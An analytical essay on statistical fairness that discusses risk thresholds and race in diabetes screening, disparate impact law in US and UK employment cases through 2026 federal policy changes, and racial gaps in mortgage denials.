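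Effects on other people also complicate the rule. A test for an infectious disease protects the patient's contacts as well as the patient. If finding a case is worth an extra e to other people, the cutoff falls to c/(b + e). This extra value is probably higher for a nurse than for someone who works alone at home, so two patients with the same risk may warrant different decisions.

Finally, people may disagree about the goal. A university may want both well-prepared students and a diverse class, for example. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants competing for 250,000 places. Applying any one of five formal definitions of fairness led to a class that was less prepared and less diverse than the university could have achieved without it. Statistical parity was not one of the five. The researchers acknowledge that parity can sometimes be among the best available compromises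 when places are limited, so their case against it is much weaker in admissions than in diabetes screening.

### Whether doctors should use race

Race is a crude proxy for the causes of diabetes. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* found that, among members of a Northern California health plan, diabetes was more common in Filipino and South Asian adults than in Chinese adults. A single estimate for "Asian" patients will therefore be too high for some and too low for others. Aggarwal and colleagues' sample was too small to examine such differences.

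This is a reason to look for better predictors, but it doesn't favor equal rates. The threshold rule applies to the best available estimate of risk, whether or not the estimate uses race. So far, race has been hard to replace. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tried a model that left out race but included factors such as waist size, family history, income, health insurance and access to food. Its estimates were still miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups.

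Ignoring race leads to predictable mistakes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. A model using only age and BMI puts the patient's risk at 1.15%, below the cutoff, although the true figure is close to 2%. Such a model would deny a worthwhile test to nearly 14% of Asian patients and recommend an unnecessary one to about 9% of White patients. It would screen roughly 79% of Asian adults and 85% of White adults, which is closer to parity than the original 93% and 76%, even though the decisions are worse for both groups.

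Apart from its effect on accuracy, using race may also encourage doctors and patients to believe that races differ inherently, or may reduce trust in medicine. Supporters reply that race can be useful without being a biological cause. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* points out that using race may offset inequities left by past or continuing racism. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that race is like any other predictive covariate, and that patients of all races do better when doctors take it into account.

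The measured benefit of using race is small, though. Coots and colleagues assumed that a test costs $100 and that finding a case is worth 70 times as much. Under those assumptions, adding race to a model based on age and BMI was worth about $1.50 per person. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian adults, $1.60 for White adults, and five cents or less for Black and Hispanic adults. Most people received the same recommendation with or without race, including 84% of Asian adults and 97% of Black adults. Most of those whose recommendation changed were near the cutoff, where the test is worth about as much as it costs. Coots and colleagues conclude that a serious concern such as loss of trust might outweigh the clinical benefit of using race.

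By the same reasoning, equal rates would make both groups worse off here, but not by much. Under the 85% policy, about 8% of Asian adults would lose a test. None of them would have a risk above 2.5%, and a test at that risk is worth a net $75 on these assumptions, so the average loss would be at most $6 per Asian adult. For White adults, it would be at most about $3.

Including race in risk estimates matters more when treatment is scarce, because the cutoff for treatment is then far above the risk at which its benefits equal its drawbacks. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, studied heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Without rationing, at least 95% of people received the same recommendation whether or not their risk estimates included race. For every group, the gain from including race was at most equivalent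 to successfully treating 17 more people per 10,000 with no drawbacks. When only the quarter of patients at highest risk could receive statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease, the gain for Black patients rose to about 80 per 10,000.

### When deprivation causes the difference

Differences in diabetes rates may themselves reflect injustice. The USPSTF cites strong evidence linking diabetes to socioeconomic status and to people's food and physical surroundings, though it notes that differences in body fat may partly explain the higher rate among Asian Americans. A critic could argue that doctors who accept the gap in screening are treating the effects of poverty as natural.

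But the value of testing a person depends on their level of risk, whatever its cause. Suppose poor food and housing raise the risk in one neighborhood from 1% to 3%. If a test costs $100 and finding a case is worth $5,000, the expected result of testing a resident changes from a $50 loss to a $50 gain. Insisting on the same screening rate as in a healthier neighborhood would deny tests to people whose deprivation is the reason they need them. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani reach the same conclusion about using race when society can also act to prevent the underlying causes of disease.

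In screening, injustice increases a group's need for the test, so the threshold rule gives that group more tests. The employer's certificate requirement instead gave Group 2 fewer jobs, because unjust schooling had left fewer of its members with the certificate.

The rule can still go wrong if b or c differs between groups. People who can't afford treatment gain less from a diagnosis. If b fell from $5,000 to $2,500 for this reason, the cutoff would rise from 2% to 4%, and a doctor who followed the rule would test fewer people in the deprived neighborhood. Equal screening rates wouldn't solve this problem, because a diagnosis is worth little without treatment. Making treatment affordable would restore the benefit and return the cutoff to 2%.

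A group with a lower rate of disease may still benefit more from detecting it. Black women in the United States are less likely than White women to get breast cancer, but Coots and colleagues note that their death rate from it is 40% higher. If earlier detection would prevent more deaths among Black women, doctors should screen them at a lower level of risk.

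## Employment tests and the legal idea of a justified disparity

A doctor and a patient both want a diabetes test to find the disease, but the interests of an employer and a job applicant are less aligned. The employer chooses the test, sets the passing score and keeps the records, while an applicant who fails doesn't get the job. If one group fails more often, the employer has a motive to say that the gap reflects real differences in ability, and the applicant usually has no way to check this claim.

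US courts have considered when a disparity is justified for more than fifty years, mostly under Title VII. The hard cases concern what a claimant must show besides a gap between groups, and how good the employer's explanation for the gap must be.

### Duke Power's diploma requirement

Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. The company already required a high school diploma for jobs outside the labor department, and on the day the statute took effect it added two aptitude tests.

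Both requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The gap in diplomas existed because Jim Crow laws had left many Black North Carolinians with a poor education, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Griggs v. Duke Power, 1971* explains.

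Willie Griggs and other Black employees sued Duke Power. The lower courts ruled for the company because they found no intent to discriminate, but in 1971 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the employees. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, held that a requirement that shuts out one group and has no proven connection to the job is illegal even if the employer meant well. Duke Power said its requirements would raise the general quality of its workforce, but it had never studied whether they did. Employees with neither a diploma nor a test score were performing well in the same departments and winning promotions.

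As in the certificate example, the requirement explained the gap without justifying it. But the ruling did not hold employers responsible for segregated schools. If a diploma had predicted performance and there had been no equally good substitute, Duke Power could have kept the requirement, even though unjust schooling was why fewer Black applicants met it.

### Who has to prove what

*Griggs* left open which gaps count. Wards Cove Packing ran salmon canneries in Alaska, where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the workers in better-paid noncannery jobs were white. The claimants relied on this contrast. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected the comparison because cannery workers are not the applicants for jobs such as engineer or accountant. If 10% of the qualified applicants for engineering jobs and 10% of the engineers are nonwhite, the hiring of engineers has produced no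 gap, even if 80% of the cannery workers are nonwhite.

The Court had another reason for requiring claimants to tie a gap to a specific practice. If raw workforce figures were enough to bring employers to trial, it reasoned, racial quotas would be the "only practicable option" for many of them.

In a second part of the ruling, the Court had said that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, after which the claimant had to persuade the judge that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of persuasion on the employer. The change matters most when there is too little evidence to tell whether a test predicts performance. The claimant would have lost such a case under the 1989 rule, but the employer loses it under the 1991 statute.

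Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice, except where the parts of a hiring process cannot be separated for analysis. It also banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose test produces a large gap between groups can still replace, reweight or defend the test.

### Checking a test against the job

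Employers defend a test by validating it, which means gathering evidence that it measures something the job requires. The Uniform Guidelines, as the Office of Legal Counsel summarizes them, recognize three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related validity: scores correlate with an important part of work behavior.
- Content validity: the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
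- Construct validity: the test measures a general trait, and the trait matters for the job.

In a criterion study, the employer first analyzes the job to decide what good performance is. The employer then gives the test to a group of workers, records how well they perform on the job, and compares their scores with their performance. Ideally the employer also hires some people with low scores, since otherwise nobody learns how they would have done.

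Suppose an employer tests applicants and hires 200 of them without considering their scores. A year later, 70 of the 100 with the higher scores are doing satisfactory work, compared with 50 of the 100 with the lower scores. The correlation is about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, so the study meets the Guidelines' usual 5% standard. An employer with 40 new hires and the same proportions (14 of 20 against 10 of 20) would not meet it, because chance would produce that result about 20% of the time. Many employers are too small to validate a test this way, even if the test is good.

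The measure of job performance can also be flawed. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers, because there was no way to tell what standard the supervisors had used. The study also covered only experienced white workers, although the company gave the tests to inexperienced applicants, many of whom were not white. If supervisors underrate Black workers, a test can predict the ratings accurately and still predict job performance poorly.

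Even a valid test can produce a much larger gap than the difference in how well people would do the job. Suppose two groups' average scores are half a standard deviation apart. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Suppose also that scores have a correlation of 0.4 with performance in each group, and that a given score predicts the same performance whichever group a person belongs to. The groups' average performance then differs by only

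0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations.

A test cutoff that passes 80% of Group 1 passes only 63% of Group 2. If the employer could choose people by their future performance instead, a standard that 80% of Group 1 met would admit about 74% of Group 2.

Among people who would perform equally well, members of Group 2 score lower on average by

0.5 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.42 standard deviations.

So a capable person in Group 2 is more likely to fail than an equally capable person in Group 1, although the test predicts performance equally well in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues identified the same conflict in risk scores. This conflict is a good reason for the last step of the legal test, which lets the claimant win by pointing to a better alternative. A test that measures performance more directly might be more accurate and have a smaller gap.

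### New Haven's firefighters

The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams in 2003 to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. The Justice Department reported the totals in a brief to the Supreme Court: 34 of 77 candidates passed the lieutenant exam, and 22 of 41 passed the captain exam. The results by race were:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
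| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The minority pass rates were between 0.34 and 0.59 times the white rates, so both exams failed the four-fifths rule. The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers, which left ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant posts, all of them white, and nine eligible for the seven captain posts, seven of them white and two Hispanic. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued for disparate treatment.

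The successful candidates won five to four in the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that discarding the exam results because of those candidates' race was itself discrimination, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose a disparate impact case. The gap in pass rates was enough to start such a case but didn't supply that basis, because the city would have lost only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

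The majority found little evidence of either. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and surveyed them about their duties, and the Supreme Court (2009) cited the company's "painstaking analyses of the questions asked." The city's union contract weighted the written exam at 60% and the oral exam at 40%. Giving the oral exam more weight might have helped minority candidates, but the majority saw no evidence that this would have been equally valid. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the city had good reason to doubt that a mostly multiple-choice exam could identify people able to command others at a fire.

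Her doubt about the weighting deserved more attention than it got. Michael Briscoe, a Black candidate for lieutenant, later sued the city over the weighting, saying he had the highest oral score but ranked only 24th overall. A federal appeals court allowed his suit to go ahead in 2011. *Ricci* had settled that the gap alone didn't entitle New Haven to discard the exam, but not whether 60–40 was the right way to score it.

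### Whether claimants must explain the gap

The Supreme Court considered causation again in 2015, in a housing case. A Texas agency that awarded tax credits for low-income housing had approved 49.7% of the proposed units in areas with almost no white residents, but 37.4% in areas that were almost entirely white. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas group, argued that these decisions kept the city segregated.

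By five votes to four, the Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a federal statute on housing discrimination. But it told lower courts to apply a "robust causality requirement," so that defendants would not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create." The group that sued had to connect the gap to a particular policy, and when the case went back to the trial court, a judge found that it had not. Other factors also affect where the housing is built. Developers choose where to propose it, and federal law sets some of the criteria for awarding credits.

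The UK Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff who wanted promotion to pass a Core Skills Assessment. A 2010 report found that minority candidates passed at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or older at 37% of the rate of younger ones. Chance would produce such gaps about one time in a thousand, but nobody knew what caused them.

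The Court of Appeal had said that the claimants must show why the test put their group at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that under the Equality Act 2010, claimants must show that the requirement causes the group's disadvantage but need not explain why it does, and that statistics can be enough. The employer can still show that the test is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It can also show that a particular claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing.

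Letting claimants challenge a gap without explaining it seems right for a test that everyone takes, because the employer designed or bought the test and holds the answer sheets. If claimants had to supply the explanation, employers whose gaps were hardest to explain would be the safest from challenge. An unexplained gap may be harmless, which is why the employer gets a chance to justify the test.

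The Court decided a second appeal in the same judgment, this time in the employer's favour. The Prison Service paid its chaplains partly by length of service, and it had employed no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002, so Muslim chaplains earned less on average. The reason for the gap was known and had nothing to do with hostility to Muslims. Lady Hale held that the pay scale still put them at a disadvantage and that the employer had to justify it. An employment tribunal had already found the scale justified while the service moved to a shorter one, and the Court let that finding stand.

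British and American law are closer on this point than the phrase "robust causality" suggests. The Texas claimants lost because they couldn't connect a gap to a policy, while the Home Office staff could because everyone had taken the same test. An American claimant with pass rates for a single exam has usually been able to get past the first step too, without having to explain why the groups scored differently.

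### How the cutoff changes the measure

A test's pass rate depends on the cutoff as well as the scores. *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?*, published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, shows how much the choice of cutoff can distort a comparison of pass rates. The table extends its example. The two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages half a standard deviation apart, and only the cutoff changes from row to row.

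| Group 1 passing | Group 2 passing | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 0.45 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.92 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.98 | 3.4 | 2 |

An employer whose cutoff passes 80% of Group 1 narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer lowers the cutoff so that 95% of Group 1 passes, it satisfies the rule comfortably with the same applicants and the same answers. But the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.8 to 2.5, so someone who compares failure rates will conclude that the disparity got worse.

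Courts and agencies have used both measures. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case over a test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court described the disparity by saying that Black applicants failed four times as often as white applicants. Guidance published with the Uniform Guidelines allows comparing failures when passing is so common that no employer could violate the four-fifths rule. The Federalist Society article concludes that if passing the test entirely decides the outcome, as in a bar exam, the cutoff doesn't affect the size of the disparate impact.

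That conclusion is persuasive about how different the groups are, since they remain half a standard deviation apart, but it is less persuasive about who gets hurt. The lower cutoff reduces failures in Group 2 from 37 per hundred to 13, and Group 2's excess over Group 1 from 17 per hundred to 8. An applicant would reasonably call that an improvement. Anyone who reports one of the two ratios should also report the pass rates.

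The four-fifths rule is also stricter for selective employers. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75 and the second passes with 0.81, even though the gap in hiring rates is half a percentage point at the first and 17 points at the second.

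When a test is only the first stage of selection, a favorable final result for a group doesn't excuse a disparity in who passes the test. A Connecticut state agency gave candidates for supervisor a written test that 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Black candidates who failed the test could still challenge it, because Title VII protects each individual and promoting other Black candidates did not remedy the harm to those who failed.

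### Software built to pass

Many employers now use software to score résumés, questionnaires or recorded interviews. Developers often check this software against the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim consider this practice a mistake about the law.

They are more worried about using the ratio as a target. Investigators compute it after the fact to find practices that deserve a closer look, but a developer can instruct a program to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Developers of hiring software often test a finished model, remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap, rebuild it and repeat until it passes. The model then passes the check that would otherwise have prompted someone to investigate it.

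Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 applicants in Group 1 and 30 of 100 in Group 2. The developer rebuilds it so that it selects 40 in Group 2, which raises the ratio of the two selection rates from 0.6 to 0.8. The ten additional people might be capable applicants whom the first model overlooked, perhaps because it gave too much weight to which college they attended. But the ratio would also be 0.8 if the new model were so much less accurate for Group 2 that it chose the extra ten almost at random.

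Developers can also improve the figure without changing the model, by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data or by using a data set too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Sometimes they can also choose whom to count. If a program searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the pool might be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications. Even without manipulation, a model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta, where different people apply.

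Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates. Such comparisons don't use records of past performance, so biased records can't distort them. They also give developers a reason to look for alternatives, and there are often several models with similar accuracy but quite different gaps in selection rates. But a developer's training data include how past workers performed, whereas a later investigator can't learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. Raghavan and Kim therefore propose that audits before deployment also report how accurate the model is, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether its scores are calibrated. These checks are a statistical version of test validation and, like the study in *Albemarle*, are only as reliable as the performance records they use.

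New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires much less. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish them. For a tool that selects people, the impact ratio is the ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses.

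For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. In the cutoff example, if the two groups are the same size, about 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 are above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.67. An employer would publish that figure whatever cutoff it actually used. If it passed everyone but the bottom few percent, the ratio of its actual pass rates would be above 0.9, and if it interviewed only the top tenth, the ratio would be far below 0.67.

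The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that a tool predicts performance. It lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, and can still be sued for discrimination if the ratio is 1. The audit gives applicants the figures they need to begin a disparate impact claim, but the employer doesn't have to justify the disparity until later.

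### The federal retreat since 2025

In *Washington v. Davis*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, so disparate impact claims depend on statutes and regulations. Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing the regulations and reinterpreting the statutes.

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as the law allowed. According to the Justice Department, the order's objection was that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. In December 2025 the department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its regulations under Title VI, the statute on discrimination by recipients of federal money. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, as it did into Title VII. Private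 claimants had been unable to sue under these provisions since a 2001 ruling, so the provisions already depended on federal enforcement.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel found the Guidelines unconstitutional and also proposed three limits on claims under Title VII itself.

The most important is a presumption that an employer's requirements are related to the job. Only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. The office's list of presumptively valid requirements includes background checks, SAT scores, and the two kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost over in 1971, aptitude tests and high school graduation. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related and defines that word to include meeting the burden of persuasion. The office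 answers that a stricter reading would push employers into hiring by race, and that courts should avoid readings that make a statute unconstitutional.

Next, claimants must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than "external factors or other employer practices." It is unclear what counts as an external factor. If unequal schooling does, Duke Power could have blamed the schools for the gap in diplomas. On a narrower reading, the diploma requirement caused the gap in hiring by making hiring depend on schooling.

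A claimant who proposes an alternative must prove that it would serve the employer equally well, including in cost. The employer wins if this is reasonably debatable.

All three limits rest on the view that disparate impact is only a way to detect hidden intent. *Griggs* is an awkward precedent for that view because the Court ruled against Duke Power while accepting that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding of no intent was doubtful, because the plant had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect.

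Other agencies have followed:

- OPM dropped the Guidelines from federal hiring rules but still requires agencies to use job-related methods based on an analysis of the job. The change took effect on July 31, as the law firm NT Lakis noted in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The Labor Department repealed the rules for federal contractors that contained the Guidelines, effective October 26, according to HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication.
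- The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, renounced disparate impact cases altogether, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC's own version is the main part of the Guidelines that remains. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the Guidelines, effective January 2027, and a separate proposal to end the related recordkeeping duty. No final rule had been reported by early December.

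Title VII remains in force, as do state laws, some of which are stricter, and private parties can still sue. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides the executive branch, but judges will decide for themselves what the statute means. Employers may even be worse off without the Guidelines, which, as the National Law Review points out, gave them an accepted method for proving that a test was job related. They now face the same liability with less advice on how to defend themselves, and courts may continue to apply the old validation principles.

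### The dispute over liability

Critics first point out that almost any job requirement will burden some group, because people differ by sex, race, religion and national origin in their schooling, work history, physical strength and much else. The law professor Gail Heriot, whose work the Office of Legal Counsel relies on, titled a 2020 article "Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal."

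Statistics support part of this complaint. If an employer treats everyone alike but makes ten independent comparisons among groups at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. For large employers, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. With 20,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly.

An employer who can't avoid gaps must be ready to justify them, which is expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Guidelines list as essential to document in a criterion study, 25 in a construct study and 19 in a content study. Critics say that many employers will find it cheaper to equalize selection rates across groups. Employers who do this by preferring some applicants because of race are discriminating against others, and they will rarely admit it. The critics' best example is New Haven, which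 denied promotions to people who had earned them under the announced rules to avoid a lawsuit it would probably have won.

Defenders of disparate impact can cite Duke Power, which segregated its jobs until the law changed and introduced its tests on the day of the change. The trial court still found no intent to discriminate. If claimants couldn't prove intent there, they will seldom prove it against an employer that is more discreet, or that bought its software from another company and doesn't know how it works. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) makes this argument about hiring software. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the legal question for a program should be the same as for any other hiring screen: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

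Employers also hold nearly all of the evidence. An applicant knows only that he or she was rejected, while the employer has everyone's scores and the performance records needed to check them. Since 1966 companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The agency called the reports burdensome and unnecessary for enforcement. Ending them would leave the public with less information. The reports are crude, and after *Wards Cove* they would rarely be enough to win a case, but they can suggest where to investigate.

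Defenders reply to the worry about quotas that a gap between groups only starts an inquiry, and that an employer with a sound test wins. The statute already bans separate cutoffs for different groups, and *Ricci* gave rejected candidates a remedy when an employer overreacts to a gap. This reply is good for employers who can validate their tests, but weaker for a company with 40 new hires, which may have a sound test and no practical way to prove it with its own data.

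The two sides would decide many cases the same way. Under either approach, a test that predicts performance well should survive, and a requirement that nobody can connect to the job should fail. They disagree about requirements that sound sensible but nobody has checked. Under the presumption proposed by the Office of Legal Counsel, the employer can keep such a requirement, while under *Griggs* the employer has to produce evidence or drop it. Requiring a diploma for power plant workers sounded sensible in 1965, but the company's own personnel records contained evidence against it.

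## Mortgage lending and the choice of covariates

US mortgage lenders have to publish many of the records that might explain a gap in lending, whereas rejected job applicants seldom see the equivalent records for hiring. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 covers about 95% of mortgage lending. Its public records include each applicant's race and income, the size of the loan and the lender's decision, but not credit scores, on which lenders rely heavily. Researchers have therefore argued for decades about how much of the gap between Black and white applicants would remain in a fuller comparison.

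### What the public records explain

In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants for mortgages to buy a main home, a raw disparity of 15.1 percentage points, according to *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026). Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be denied, yet the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 0.83, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

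Other counts for the same year give smaller gaps because they cover different loans. The National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025) includes home improvement loans and gives rates of 27.4% and 14.0%. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *The State of Equitable Homeownership 2025* (2025) gives 27.1% and 16.5%. The unadjusted gap therefore ranges from about 11 to 15 percentage points.

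García and Garriga then added covariates to a regression, which estimates how much more likely lenders were to refuse a Black applicant than a white applicant who was alike in those covariates. (The raw gap is slightly smaller here because some records lack the necessary information.)

| Covariates | Black–white gap in denials |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6 points |
| Income and loan amount | 12.3 |
| Income, loan amount and loan type | 13.9 |
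| Income, loan amount, loan type and debt-to-income ratio | 11.1 |
| Income, loan amount, loan type and state | 12.1 |
| Income, loan amount, loan type and lender | 7.8 |

The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments, including the new mortgage. Adjusting for this ratio, income, loan amount and loan type removes about a quarter of the raw gap. A separate decomposition using the same four covariates attributes up to 41% of the gap to them. As with the fair rate at Berkeley, the share they explain depends on whose pattern of decisions serves as the standard.

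Adjusting for covariates can also reveal a gap. Lenders refused Asian applicants 2 percentage points less often than white applicants. But Asian applicants had higher incomes, and when incomes and loan amounts were similar, lenders refused them about 4.6 percentage points more often.

The worry about all of these figures is omitted-variable bias, a wrong estimate of discrimination caused by leaving out a factor that properly bears on the decision. Suppose a missed mortgage payment makes a lender 40 points more likely to refuse an applicant of any group, and that 30% of Group 2 have missed a payment but only 15% of Group 1. A comparison that ignores missed payments will show a gap of

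0.40 × (30 − 15) = 6 points

even if the lender treats everyone alike.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on García and Garriga's account of why adjusting for loan type widened the gap. They note that Black applicants rely heavily on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which they say lenders refuse more often. But adjusting for a factor that makes refusal more likely and is more common among Black applicants should narrow the gap. The wider gap makes more sense if government-backed loans are easier to get at a given income and loan size. By 2023 and 2024, according to the same paper, lenders refused conventional loans most often.

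The largest drop comes from comparing people who applied to the same lender. Black applicants more often apply to lenders with high denial rates, much as women at Berkeley applied to crowded departments. (The paper says the 7.8-point figure also holds debt-to-income ratios equal, but its table of results shows no such adjustment.) As with departments, adjusting for the lender tests how each lender treats its own applicants, not whether Black families have an equal chance of getting a mortgage. Lenders can also influence who applies to them through where they open branches and whom they advertise to.

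The remaining 7.8 points could easily reflect credit history. García and Garriga estimate that the gap would vanish if the missing factors mattered only about a third as much as the measured ones, which they consider plausible. Lenders gave credit history as the main reason for 37% of refusals of Black applicants and 31% of refusals of white applicants.

### Adding credit histories

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston were the first to collect the missing data on a large scale. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues asked local lenders for 38 further facts about applications from 1990, including missed payments, bankruptcies, debts and the value of the property. They obtained about 3,000 usable applications. Lenders had refused 28% of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of the white ones. Adjusting for the new information reduced the gap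 from 18 percentage points to about 8.

More than half of the raw gap was therefore poor evidence of how lenders treated similar applicants, but a substantial gap remained. Critics disputed this remaining gap on several grounds. The economist Stan Liebowitz pointed to implausible entries in the data, but James Carr and Isaac Megbolugbe of Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, cleaned the data and still found an effect of race.

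The economist Gary Becker argued that researchers should look at defaults instead. He reasoned that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they accepted should default less often. But average default rates are weak evidence for or against discrimination, because they include a group's safest borrowers, and only the borderline cases show what standard the lender applied. This problem is called infra-marginality.

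Later studies covered far more applications but had less information about each. In 2021 the Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed over two million applications for conventional home loans from 2019. After adjusting for 17 factors, it found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white applicants. A Financial Times analysis of 39.5 million applications found lenders 2.1 times as likely to refuse Black applicants, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Racial Gaps In Mortgage Denials Persist Despite Industry Progress*.

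Lenders' trade groups objected that the Markup's analysis lacked credit scores. They are correct, and the Boston results show how much that omission can matter. But the objection is awkward for the industry to make because, as Truthout's *For People of Color, Banks Are Shutting the Door to Homeownership* points out, lenders attribute the gap to factors that they have fought to keep out of public view. Without credit scores, a comparison can't establish either that lenders are biased or that the scores would explain the whole gap.

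Percentages such as the Markup's also sound larger than the gaps they describe. If lenders refuse 5% of white applicants, "80% more likely" means they refuse 9% of similar Black applicants, a gap of 4 percentage points.

The best evidence on the missing credit scores comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), in which the economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential government records of applications from 2018 and 2019. The records included credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, programs that assess an application before a loan officer makes the final decision. Public data on home purchases show a raw Black–white gap of about 13 percentage points in those years, though the study's sample was not identical. After the economists adjusted for the risk factors they could observe, gaps of only 1 to 2 points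 remained between white applicants and the minority groups.

Bhutta and colleagues also used the software to check for risk factors missing from their data. The programs don't take race into account. If they recommend fewer approvals for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same credit score, debts and down payment, the difference must come from something else in the file, such as details of the credit report that the researchers lack. Loan officers can see those details too. The researchers found such differences and concluded that missing risk factors explain at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points.

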